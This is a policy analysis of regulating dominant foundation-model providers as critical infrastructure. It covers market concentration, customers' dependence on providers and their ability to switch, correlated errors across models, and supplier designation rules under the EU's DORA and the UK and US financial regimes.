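# Regulating dominant suppliers of foundation models as critical infrastructure

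## What model providers supply and what kinds of regulation exist

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once, at high cost, and that many different products run on. A model provider develops such a model and sells access to it. A deployer is a business or public body that builds a service on someone else's model, such as a bank with a customer chatbot or a hospital with a tool that summarises patient notes. A few providers supply many deployers, a pattern governments have seen before in cloud computing, card payments and computer chips. Each of these is a critical input, meaning a good or service that many firms cannot quickly replace and whose loss would stop them at the same time. Authorities have responded by placing special duties on some of the suppliers, such as keeping the service running, letting customers leave, or serving competitors on equal terms. Whether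 such duties suit model providers depends on what these firms sell and what could go wrong with it.

### From chip to deployer

Most deployers don't have a copy of the model they use. Their software sends text to the provider's computers through an application programming interface (API), a documented way for one program to send requests to another. The model runs on those computers and sends back an answer. Many customers pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that the model reads or writes, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* explains. A deployer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the deployer's own data, but the adapted version of a closed model normally stays on the provider's computers too. The provider can therefore alter or retire the model after the sale, subject to the contract.

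Cloud companies resell the same models. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells AI developer Anthropic's Claude models to businesses through its Bedrock platform. Fortune (2026) put Amazon's stake in Anthropic at roughly $74 billion on paper and reported that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over a decade. According to Hindustan Times, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic, resell its Claude models and compete with it.

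*Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026), given to a US Senate committee, describes the AI supply chain as four layers, with applications at the top, followed by models, cloud computing and chips. The law article *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* traces the chip layer's own supply chain from Nvidia, which designs most AI processors, to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes them, and then to the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the smallest circuits.

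Because models can reach customers through a chain of suppliers, duties that fall only on the firm named in the contract can miss the firm whose decisions or systems cause a failure. A bank that buys Claude through Bedrock contracts with AWS, but Anthropic decides when to withdraw a version of the model. Another bank that contracts with two model providers to reduce its risk may still depend on a single cloud that runs both.

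The alternative to using a developer's API is to run an open-weight model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download the model and run it. If the developer goes out of business, the deployer's copy keeps working, though the deployer still needs chips or a cloud to run it on.

### Why the suppliers are few

At the end of 2026, the leading providers are Anthropic, OpenAI (GPT models) and Google (Gemini). The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers such as Moonshot.

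The list of providers is short in large part because of the cost structure. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, distinguish a large fixed cost for initial training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each field of use, and a low cost for each request the model answers. Without the adaptation costs, the average cost per unit of use is F/q + c, where F is the cost of training, q is the number of units sold, and c is the cost of serving one unit. If training costs $1 billion and serving a unit costs $1, a provider that sells a billion units must charge $2 per unit to break even, while one that sells 100 million must charge $11. An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more firms could. Economists have long applied the term to water mains and local electricity wires.

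*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in Tom's Hardware, estimates that the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and at least $5.9 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude. Providers have to keep paying to develop new models because competing ones overtake each model within months.

One firm will not necessarily end up with the market. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, saw forces pointing towards natural monopoly when OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. A little over a year later, they counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4. One of them, xAI, had reached third place in a widely used ranking within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. They still warned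 about concentration, but as a future risk. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that use was spread over about a dozen providers and that chipmaking, further upstream, was far more concentrated.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts a market like the electricity grid, with several providers, near-commodity prices and users capturing most of the value. *An Antimonopoly Approach* doubts that open models will bring this about, because they depend on the same concentrated cloud and chip markets, and because a dominant firm can use open software to extend its own platform, as Google did with Android. The evidence so far favours a middle position, in which training costs keep the number of leading providers small but have not kept the same firm in the lead. Even if prices fall to commodity levels, other questions such as reliability would remain. Governments closely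 regulate the reliability of electricity, although it is a highly uniform product.

### What could go wrong

Dependence on a few providers can cause harm in five ways, and a regulatory duty that addresses one of them may not help with the others.

1. The service stops. On 3 September 2026 three AI providers reported disruptions that began at about 6.30 in the morning Pacific time and lasted two to three hours, according to the trade publication ITPro.
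2. Customers are locked in. A company that has fitted its prompts, tests and working routines to one model may sit through a price rise because rebuilding on another model would cost more.
3. A rival is refused or treated worse. A provider that sells both a model and a coding assistant could give its own assistant the newest version months before competing assistants can buy it.
4. Prices are excessive. A provider with no close competitor could charge far more per token than it needs to cover training and running costs, and its deployers would have to pay.
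5. Supply is cut by insolvency or a government. A provider that has ordered more computing capacity than its sales can pay for might fail and take its API down with it, or a government might order it to stop serving some class of customer.

Excessive pricing is hard to recognise in this industry because wide margins over running costs can be expected whether or not a provider abuses market power. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026. The company still made an operating loss over those six months because it also had to pay for training and research.

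Financial trouble or a dispute with a government could lead to a cut-off. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the capacity arrives, compared with revenue of about $46 billion a year at the mid-2026 pace. Revenue had grown fourteenfold in a year, so these figures do not mean the company will fail, but they do show how much it depends on continued growth. Built In's *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over whether companies or the state should set the limits on how such models operate.

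Another danger is that a flaw in one model reaches every product that runs on it, even when the service keeps running and nobody behaves badly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or corrupts several apparently separate services at the same time. *An Antimonopoly Approach* describes a single medical diagnosis model whose flawed training data leads to plausible but wrong answers, so that doctors in many places make the same mistake. *The Invisible Backbone*, a US policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the same point about security holes, which can pass from one model into the software built on it.

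The shared flaw is hard to regulate because it can be invisible. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls this problem silent degradation. A provider changes the underlying model, or a deployer's customers slowly change, and the system's answers get worse while still arriving on time and in the right format. Shelby's example is a credit-scoring model at a firm that starts serving a new group of customers. The scores become less accurate while every measure of availability stays normal, so monitoring that records only whether the service responded will not detect the problem.

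### Three meanings of "critical infrastructure regulation"

People who call for regulating AI as critical infrastructure may mean resilience oversight, public-utility economic regulation, or government protection of a sector. These have different purposes and legal mechanisms, and confusing them often leads people to misunderstand each other.

Resilience oversight is based on the assumption that systems will fail. In the United Kingdom, as Shelby sets out, financial firms must identify their important business services, set an "impact tolerance" for each, which is the greatest disruption they could accept, and show that they would stay within it in severe but plausible conditions. A 2023 law extends this approach to suppliers by letting the Treasury designate a "critical third party", a technology supplier that financial regulators then oversee directly because many financial firms depend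 on it. The EU's parallel regime, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied since January 2025. The EU's AI Act is a safety law concerned instead with whether a system is safe, fair and properly documented, and a system can meet all these requirements while the firm using it has no way to carry on if the provider goes down. Resilience oversight, however, does little about prices or a provider's refusal to supply a competitor, and a tolerance measured in hours of outage does not cover silent degradation.

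Economic regulation deals with the supplier's power over its customers. Its usual justification is natural monopoly, or something near it. When competition cannot constrain the supplier, a public authority sets some of the terms. *An Antimonopoly Approach* draws on an American tradition with several tools for this. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railways from carrying the goods of companies in which they had a stake, so that they could not favour their own freight. Other rules required carriers to publish their prices and charge every customer the same, or let telephone subscribers keep their numbers when they switched companies. Vipra and Korinek suggested in 2023 that the producers of the most advanced models might need regulation of this kind, with reasonable prices, quality standards and equal access.

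Two legal ideas recur in such proposals. A common carrier is a business, such as a railway or telephone company, that must serve anyone who asks and pays, without unfair preference. This duty covers the whole business and applies before any refusal. An essential facility is something that competitors need and cannot reasonably build for themselves, and a court usually imposes the duty to share it after the owner has refused access. Under the American test, a monopolist must control the facility, a competitor must be unable in practice to duplicate it, the monopolist must have denied access, and access must be feasible. *An Antimonopoly Approach* argues that foundation models could qualify, since most businesses could never afford to build one. But the monopolist requirement seems hard to meet while several providers sell models of similar quality, because a deployer turned away by one can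 go to another. The US Supreme Court has also been reluctant to endorse the doctrine, reasoning that a firm forced to share its advantage has less reason to invest in it.

Cohen raises a more basic objection to the utility approach in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*. She argues that public-utility regulation is mainly about access to infrastructure and what it produces, and that it has handled other problems badly, such as where the inputs come from. That seems right for a flaw in a model that many deployers share, because an equal-access rule would give them all the same defective model on the same terms.

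American law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. When the government recognises a sector as critical, it names a lead agency and sets up channels through which companies and officials share information about threats. AI is not on the US list, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the President to add it. The group's paper separately asks Congress for power to set security baselines, which suggests that recognition alone may bring meetings, maps of assets and warnings without placing any binding duty on companies. Recognition also covers a whole industry, including chipmakers and data centres, whereas in the regimes that impose special duties, designation is a formal decision about a named firm or service.

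### Why compare cloud, payments and semiconductors

Cloud computing, card payments and semiconductors each have a few suppliers, many dependent customers and a history of public intervention, but each resembles the model market only in part. Cloud computing is the most similar, since it is in the same supply chain, has high fixed costs and makes customers pay to leave. But a cloud server behaves much the same after an update, whereas a new version of a model can answer the same question differently, and Korinek and Vipra counted seven updates from OpenAI in under 20 months. Of the three industries, card payments have the longest experience with price caps and equal access. But their product is standardised and changes slowly, and a card is useful because so many shops accept it, which is not true of a model. Governments have responded to scarce semiconductor supplies that come from one or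 two places mostly with subsidies and export controls. But a chip keeps working after its maker has gone, and one company may be the world's only source of a chipmaking machine, while deployers can choose among several models. The reasons for refusing customers also differ. Card networks exclude merchants over fraud and money laundering, and governments largely decide which foreign buyers are refused advanced chips. A model provider may have to refuse someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, often on its own judgment and thin evidence. A competitor refused on those grounds will have trouble telling whether the reason was safety or commercial advantage.

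## Measuring how much others depend on a provider

Before an authority can place special duties on a supplier, it has to find out how much other firms depend on that supplier. Market share is the easiest figure to get but a poor guide by itself, because a supplier with a tenth of the market may be harder to replace than one with a third if several payment systems cannot do without something it runs. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, calls an AI service critical if its failure could significantly impair a financial firm's viability, critical operations or ability to meet legal obligations. Whether the failure would also hurt the wider system depends on how many firms use the same supplier, whether they could replace it, and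 how quickly the service would recover.

### Market share and concentration

Economists usually summarize market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each firm's percentage share and add the results, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight.

For example, Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Annual Revenue Run Rate Topped Half a Trillion Dollars* (2026) puts worldwide cloud market shares for the first quarter of 2026 at 28% for Amazon, 21% for Microsoft and 14% for Google. Synergy's business is selling such data to the industry. The squares of the three shares add up to 1,421. Other firms hold the remaining 37%. If they are all tiny, they add almost nothing to the index. If none is larger than Google, they add the most when two have 14% each and one has 9%, which raises the total to 1,894.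 The American merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so these three shares alone do not show whether the cloud market qualifies.

The answer also depends on how the market is defined. In the same quarter the three firms held 67% of the public cloud market, which excludes privately hosted services. If they divided that 67% in the same proportions, their contribution to the index would rise from 1,421 to about 1,607. The two combined shares are easy to confuse. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) reports a combined 67% for the following quarter, but the individual shares it lists (28, 20 and 15%) add up to 63%. Analysts' estimates also differ. For the third quarter of 2025, the research firm Omdia gave Microsoft 22% and Google 11%, according to Computer Weekly, while Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives 20% and 13%.

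The index can move when nothing has changed for customers. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, Amazon's share fell from 30% to 28% and Google's rose from 13% to 15%. The three firms' combined share stayed at 63%, but their contribution to the index fell from 1,469 to 1,409.

More seriously, the index does not measure what happens when a supplier stops. Suppose Amazon's cloud fails and all its customers try to move. The other suppliers were carrying 72% of the load and now have to carry 100%, which is 39% more. In general, if the failed supplier had a share s, the others' load rises by s/(1 − s), which is 16% for a supplier of Google's size. If Amazon's customers would move only to Microsoft and Google, those two would have to carry 80% more. An authority therefore needs to know how much spare capacity exists and who owns it. Members of the AI Consortium, a forum that the Bank of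 England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run with industry, worried that concentrated computing capacity could limit firms' ability to respond to a disruption, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

Some of the best evidence on the shares held by foundation model suppliers comes from regulators' surveys of financial firms. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the FCA, asked firms to list their top three outside suppliers of cloud, models and data. Among 118 respondents, the three leading model suppliers accounted for 44% of all model suppliers named, up from 18% in 2022. The equivalent cloud figure was 73%. For the next survey, published in October 2026, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 54% for the three largest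 suppliers of models through an API and 79% for cloud and computing.

Part of the rise from 18% to 54% probably comes from changes in what firms were counting. In 2024 foundation models made up 17% of AI uses, and the most common type of model was an older statistical method that banks often build themselves. By 2026 generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys, and that most of the detailed findings are based on 105 full responses.

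These percentages also count every mention equally, regardless of volume. A bank that sends 95 of every 100 requests to OpenAI and the other five to Google and Anthropic gives all three suppliers the same credit. The percentages give small and large firms equal weight too, although the ten biggest respondents in 2026 accounted for 62% of all the systems that firms rated as highly material to their business. A supplier popular with small firms could therefore rank high on mentions and matter little.

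### Whether customers could move

Substitutability is how quickly, and at what cost, customers could switch to another supplier. The Financial Stability Board suggests measuring it through the relative cost and performance of competing services, estimates of switching time, and the number of competitive suppliers. Its early 2025 survey of members received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation, and found little sign that respondents were assessing substitutability in depth.

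Public leaderboards, which rank models by the quality of their answers, are the easiest source to obtain and help an authority judge whether a good alternative exists. They do not show how long a particular bank would need to rewrite its prompts, repeat its tests and have its risk committee approve the new model. For most deployers, this work is likely to take longer than finding an alternative. Firms themselves seem to know little about how long it would take. Lewis Silkin reports that in the 2026 UK survey, many firms described their cloud suppliers as both highly critical and difficult to replace, yet only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

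Real outages offer better evidence because they show what customers do, which may differ from what they expect to do. In a 2024 working paper cited by the Financial Stability Board, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that ChatGPT outages were linked to changes in trading volume, price variability and the gap between buying and selling prices in financial markets. If traders had switched to another chatbot, an outage at one provider should have had little effect on trading. Market activity could also explain part of the link, since a hectic trading day might overload the service. Still, an authority could apply the same method to a provider's outage log and its customers' transaction records.

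### Using several suppliers

Many firms buy from more than one model provider. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), supported by the UK foreign ministry, surveyed 342 financial firms worldwide about which providers' models they used. Firms could select more than one provider. The last column shows each provider's share of mentions, calculated from the centre's counts for its ten listed providers.

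| Provider | Firms using it | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 76% | 29% |
| Google | 57% | 22% |
| Anthropic | 35% | 13% |
| Meta | 20% | 8% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| DeepSeek | 15% | 6% |

The same survey answers can therefore make OpenAI look overwhelmingly dominant or only the most used of several providers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance writes of "single-provider dominance", which overstates its findings, because the average firm selected 2.6 of the ten providers. A concentration index based on mentions is about 1,700, within the range for cloud services. The sample also leans towards young companies, and 85% of financial technology firms used OpenAI, compared with 64% of traditional institutions.

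How much safer a firm is with three providers depends on whether each can do the same job. Suppose each of three services is up 99.5% of the time and they fail independently. If a bank's fraud check can run on any of them, it will almost never be without one. If the bank uses one for fraud checks, one for customer chat and one for programming, all three are up together only 98.5% of the time, and each failure stops something. The survey data do not separate these two arrangements, so an authority would have to ask firms about their suppliers for each task. Providers also may not fail independently. In September 2026, three AI providers reported disruptions that began at about the same time.

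### Dependence through intermediaries

Financial regulators use the term "nth party" for a supplier further up the chain with which the customer has no contract. Suppose that 30 of 100 banks buy directly from one model provider, another 40 buy its models through a cloud company, and another 20 use fraud-detection software that calls one of its models. Counting only contracts with the provider would put dependence at 30%, but 90% of the banks depend on it.

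The European Union has built the most systematic tool for finding these links. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act requires every financial firm to keep a register of information, which lists all its contracts for technology services in standard tables. National authorities collect the registers and pass them to the EU's financial supervisors, who can match entries across thousands of firms because each supplier has an identification code. For services that support a critical or important function, the firm must also record how easily it could replace the supplier, whether it has an exit plan, and which subcontractors help provide the service, including each one's position in the supply chain.

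For AI the registers have several gaps:

- The standard list of service types has entries for cloud software and data analysis but none for foundation models, so supervisors have to infer from the supplier's name what the firm is buying.
- A bank that buys Claude through Amazon will list Amazon. Anthropic appears only if the service supports an important function and the bank knows, and reports, that Anthropic stands behind it.
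- A firm that downloads an open-weight model may have no contract to list. The Financial Stability Board points out that pre-trained models often come without a formal contractual relationship but still bring risk from outside.
- A register shows contracts and what they cost, but not how many requests the firm sends, to which version of a model, or for which tasks.
- Hospitals, manufacturers and public bodies do not file one.

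Firms do not always know which models they depend on either. Respondents to the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA ranked "embedded or 'hidden' models", which come inside other products, among the three risks they expected to grow most over the next three years. In 2026 outside suppliers accounted for 39% of AI systems and 53% of the highly material ones. Swiss regulators found that many smaller institutions relied on outside suppliers for all their AI applications. Yet only a fraction of the authorities in the Cambridge survey collected data on such dependence, and nearly half had no plans to begin within two years.

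An authority could close part of the gap by asking suppliers who their customers are. A model provider knows which cloud companies and software firms resell its models, and those firms know their own customers, so the authority could trace the chain down from the model. The surveys the Financial Stability Board reviewed generally left out AI suppliers.

### Whether different models fail together

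The measurements so far cover cases where a service stops. A second supplier is also meant to protect a deployer against wrong answers, which it can do only if the two models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Two models agree whenever both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On the leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, each question had three wrong options, and pairs matched 60% of the time on average, compared with a third by chance. On the one with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most questions had ten options, and pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company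 matched more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for a shared company or design, which suggests that mistakes may become more alike as models improve.

A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Comparing answers in this way could reveal a dependence that isn't listed in any register.

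They also simulated a job market with real CVs. Twenty employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% had none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable, so not all of the 20% can be counted as harm. In a related simulation, the latest models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen models did, but employers who used them hired better people, so using more diverse models can reduce accuracy.

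Models' errors seem even more closely linked in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Earlier research that Spiro cites typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If three forecasts have equally large errors and a correlation of r, averaging them leaves (1 + 2r)/3 of the error variance. That is a third for independent forecasts but 85% at a correlation of 0.77, so a bank that consulted all three models would gain very little accuracy.

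Some of the 0.77 correlation must come from questions that were hard to predict, so the figure does not show that the models share a defect. Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who say roughly 50% to everything will always miss by about half in the same direction, so their errors will correlate almost perfectly even if they work independently.

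*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author, Nikhil Garg, with the 2025 study, examined this problem with multiple-choice data. It used a method from educational testing, in which the chance that model j gets item i right is Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ). θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Any agreement beyond what this formula predicts counts as excess. Allowing for difficulty removed most of the excess, and for some pairs of models made it slightly negative.

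Their second experiment weakens this reassurance. When they fitted the method to OpenAI's models alone, the models looked unrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training. The correlation appeared only when they added other companies' models. When all the models are similar, the method attributes errors from their shared weaknesses to the difficulty of the questions. The result therefore depends on which models are in the sample and what the analyst counts as independent, so a regulator should be wary of any single number for how alike the market's models are.

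A deployer deciding whether to rely on a backup model needs to know how often both models fail together, more than why they do. If two models are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both fail on 0.25% of cases. If the second model also gets wrong half of the cases the first gets wrong, both fail on 2.5%, ten times as many. The deployer can measure this rate on its own tasks, and should repeat the test when either provider changes its model. A regulator choosing a remedy also needs to know the cause, because making firms use two providers will not help with cases that every model gets wrong, and may not help much with a defect that several models inherited from the same training data.

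### Whether concentration will last

Duties take years to set up, so a regulator also needs to judge whether today's large providers will stay large. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek gave several reasons to expect concentration besides the high cost of training. One company can build several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies could. Early leaders gain customers and experience. Computing power, good data and skilled researchers are scarce, and patents and trade secrets can keep others out. Large technology companies can also tie models to the products they already sell. The Brookings Institution, which published the paper, takes money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, though the paper's suggestion that leading producers may need to be regulated like utilities does not obviously serve those donors.

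A senior Google engineer had argued the opposite in a memo leaked in May 2023, claiming that neither Google nor OpenAI had significant barriers against competitors. The two positions are partly compatible, because Vipra and Korinek predicted concentration only among the most capable models and expected intense competition behind them. The leading providers' market power therefore depends largely on how many deployers need the best model available. If last year's quality is good enough for sorting customer complaints, a provider that raises its price will lose that work. For long programming tasks, where a small improvement can decide whether the job succeeds, a slightly weaker model may be no substitute.

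Open-weight models are the clearest evidence against lasting concentration. The best of them are months behind the leading closed models. In July 2025 the Financial Stability Board counted six models with open licences among the top 25 on one leaderboard. The Chinese developer DeepSeek became widely known only around the start of 2025, yet 15% of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey used its models, compared with 11% for Amazon's own models. Closed models are still the most widely used.

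OpenAI has also lost its early lead, but the leading three companies are still OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which Vipra and Korinek described in 2023 as the main producers of frontier models. These companies have overtaken one another, which is good for customers who want a choice of supplier but is weaker evidence that a newcomer could join them.

Falling prices are the hardest of these facts to interpret. Deployers now pay far less for a given quality of answer than in 2023, but providers' costs have fallen as well, and even a monopolist may cut prices when its costs drop. Margins would be more informative. The cost structure has also shifted. Newer reasoning models work through a problem in steps, which takes more computing power for each answer, and the Financial Stability Board notes that they may need less investment up front because they build on existing models. In the average cost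 formula F/q + c, this lowers F and raises c, which weakens the case for natural monopoly but does not remove it, since few companies have the skills and computing power to run such models at scale.

### Dominant, large or critical

A provider is dominant if it can keep its prices high, or its terms poor, for a long time without losing enough customers to make this unprofitable. The most direct evidence is what customers do after a price rise. If a provider keeps a margin m on each dollar of sales and raises its price by a fraction x, its profit grows as long as it loses less than x/(x + m) of its volume. With the 85% margin that Tom's Hardware estimated for Anthropic, a 10% rise is profitable if the company loses less than about 10.5% of its volume. If a provider made such a rise and still had 97% of its volume a year later, with no improvement in the product to explain it, that would be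 strong evidence of dominance. If a quarter of the volume left within a few months, the provider would not be dominant, even with a large market share. Providers often change the price and the model together, so an authority should look for a price rise on a version that stayed the same.

Whether a provider is critical depends on what would happen within hours or days of an outage, and a provider can be critical without any power over prices. For example, a provider with 10% of the market might supply the model that screens payments for fraud at four of a country's six largest banks. The banks could switch to another model within nine months, which limits what the provider can charge, but an outage would stop payments at all four because none could switch in an afternoon. The decisive test of criticality is how many important services stay within their impact tolerances when the provider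 is offline, in a drill or a real outage. A provider with 40% of the market would pass this test easily if its customers could reroute their requests within an hour and other providers had the capacity to handle them.

Surveys of financial firms have mostly collected counts of supplier relationships and firms' own ratings of what is critical, but these data can't establish either finding. The ratings also go out of date quickly. In 2024, UK firms rated only 12% of their foundation-model uses as highly material, but that was before generative AI made up most of their AI systems.

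## Deciding which providers to designate

Designation gives a named company a legal status based on evidence that others depend on it. The EU's AI Act singles out some models by the computing power used to train them, which indicates what a model can do rather than how many firms rely on it. An authority that wants to designate model providers because others depend on them has to use a test written for another kind of supplier.

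Existing tests for designating companies measure different things, so a model provider can easily pass one and fail another. Financial regulators in the EU and the UK look for technology suppliers whose failure would disrupt banks and markets, and American law has a similar test for payment and clearing systems. Under the Digital Markets Act, the EU designates companies that stand between businesses and their customers. Under the Digital Services Act, it designates services with very large audiences.

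### Suppliers to finance in the EU

The most detailed test comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Three European authorities apply it together, one for banking, one for insurance and pensions, and one for securities markets. They take their data mainly from financial firms' registers of technology contracts. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets out the criteria in two steps, and a provider must pass every numerical test in step one before the authorities examine it in depth. To pass, it needs all of the following:

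- In at least one category of financial firm, such as banks or insurers, it supports critical or important functions at 10% or more of the firms, and those customers hold 10% or more of the category's assets.
- Its customers include one global systemically important bank, or three banks that are systemically important within the EU or one country, or one such bank with an importance score above 3,000.
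- Its customers also include one clearing house, trading venue, securities depository or trade repository that national authorities consider systemic, or three systemic firms of other kinds, such as insurers.
- For 10% or more of the firms in a category, no other provider has the capacity to supply the same service, or moving to another provider would be highly difficult.

National authorities normally treat a bank as systemically important if it scores at least about 350 out of 10,000, so a bank that scores 3,000 dominates its home market. Read literally, the rules exclude a provider that serves every bank in Europe but no other kind of systemic firm.

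Linklaters, a law firm, reports that respondents to the Commission's consultation considered the criteria too low and poorly matched to the size and nature of the providers. The Commission left them largely unchanged. The 10% figure is easy to reach in a small category, where two customers out of 20 firms are enough. But a provider that passes step one is only examined more closely, so a low threshold mostly takes up the authorities' time.

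The replacement test is the weakest one for model providers. Authorities rely on what firms report, and few firms have tested their plans for leaving a supplier. A bank that has never tested a switch may well report that it would be easy. If enough banks do this, the provider is ruled out at step one, even if an outage would hurt them badly.

In step two, the authorities use judgment rather than fixed thresholds. They consider how severely a stoppage would affect the provider's customers, whether its systemic customers also depend on one another, how critical the service is to customers' activities and whether real alternatives exist. Since January 2025, they have also considered whether the provider relies on the same subcontractors as other providers.

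The authorities formally notify a provider they judge critical, and the provider can object. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* gives six weeks as the period for a reasoned objection. Exempt suppliers include financial firms that sell technology to other financial firms, suppliers that serve only their own corporate group, and purely domestic suppliers.

The authorities published their first designations on 18 November 2025, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), from the securities authority, ESMA. The 19 companies in ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as data-centre operators such as Equinix, telecoms companies such as Orange, consultancies such as Accenture, and the market-data firm Bloomberg.

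OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, but a bank that buys Gemini through Google's cloud is buying from a company the authorities already oversee. The same is probably true of a bank that buys an OpenAI model through Microsoft, although Microsoft does not control how OpenAI develops the model.

Regulators expect AI companies to be designated under DORA. On 2 December 2026 CNA carried a Reuters report in which Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, said that AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future, though he gave no timetable. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI firm on the list "sooner rather than later". Francesco Mazzaferro, who heads the secretariat of the European Systemic Risk Board, said that AI companies would become eligible as financial firms used the technology more widely, which implies that they may not qualify yet. These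 are forecasts, but Andries in particular is close to the evidence that a decision would be based on.

Andries also said that AI companies were interested in joining. DORA allows an undesignated provider to ask for designation, and a company might have commercial reasons to do so. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), designated providers may tell customers that direct oversight is a form of assurance, and use that argument to resist the separate checks that banks write into contracts. A provider that asks for designation would still have to convince the authorities that it is critical.

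### Suppliers to finance in the UK

In the UK, the Treasury may designate a supplier if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. When judging this, it must consider how much the services matter to essential activities, and how many and what types of financial firms use them. The test sets no numerical thresholds.

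HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties* (2024) describes the procedure. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA normally recommend a supplier, though the Treasury can act without their recommendation. If the Treasury sees merit in a recommendation, it writes to the supplier, which usually has three months to respond. The Treasury then generally decides within another three months and makes the designation by a legal instrument that Parliament does not debate. The regulators review the list regularly and can recommend removing a supplier.

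The Treasury designates a company, but the regulators oversee only the services that matter to the financial system. The Treasury's letter to the company identifies these services, and the regulators can later change the selection. This arrangement would suit a model provider that sells a homework assistant as well as an API that screens payments at large banks.

The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names one subsidiary each of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Later in the year the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*, which brought the total to nine. BlackRock supplies other investors with Aladdin, a widely used investment management platform, and Form3 runs payment technology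 for banks. Of the five, only Bloomberg was on the EU's 2025 list. The EU's exemption for financial firms may explain why BlackRock was not.

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers (HSF Kramer, 2026). After the July designations, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said only that the government might at some point need to consider specific AI firms. The Treasury intends to designate a small number of suppliers overall.

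Without thresholds, the Treasury can designate a provider that has few customers if those customers are important enough. But this makes it harder for companies to predict whether they will be designated, and for outsiders to judge whether the Treasury had good reasons for leaving a company out. The EU's numerical thresholds make its initial selection easier to check, though that selection depends on what the registers contain.

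### Named utilities and whole sectors in the United States

Title VIII of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, covers financial market utilities, which are organisations that run systems for transferring, clearing or settling payments and securities between financial institutions. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, can designate a utility as systemically important only if it finds that the utility's failure or disruption could spread serious liquidity or credit problems among institutions or markets and so threaten the stability of the financial system.

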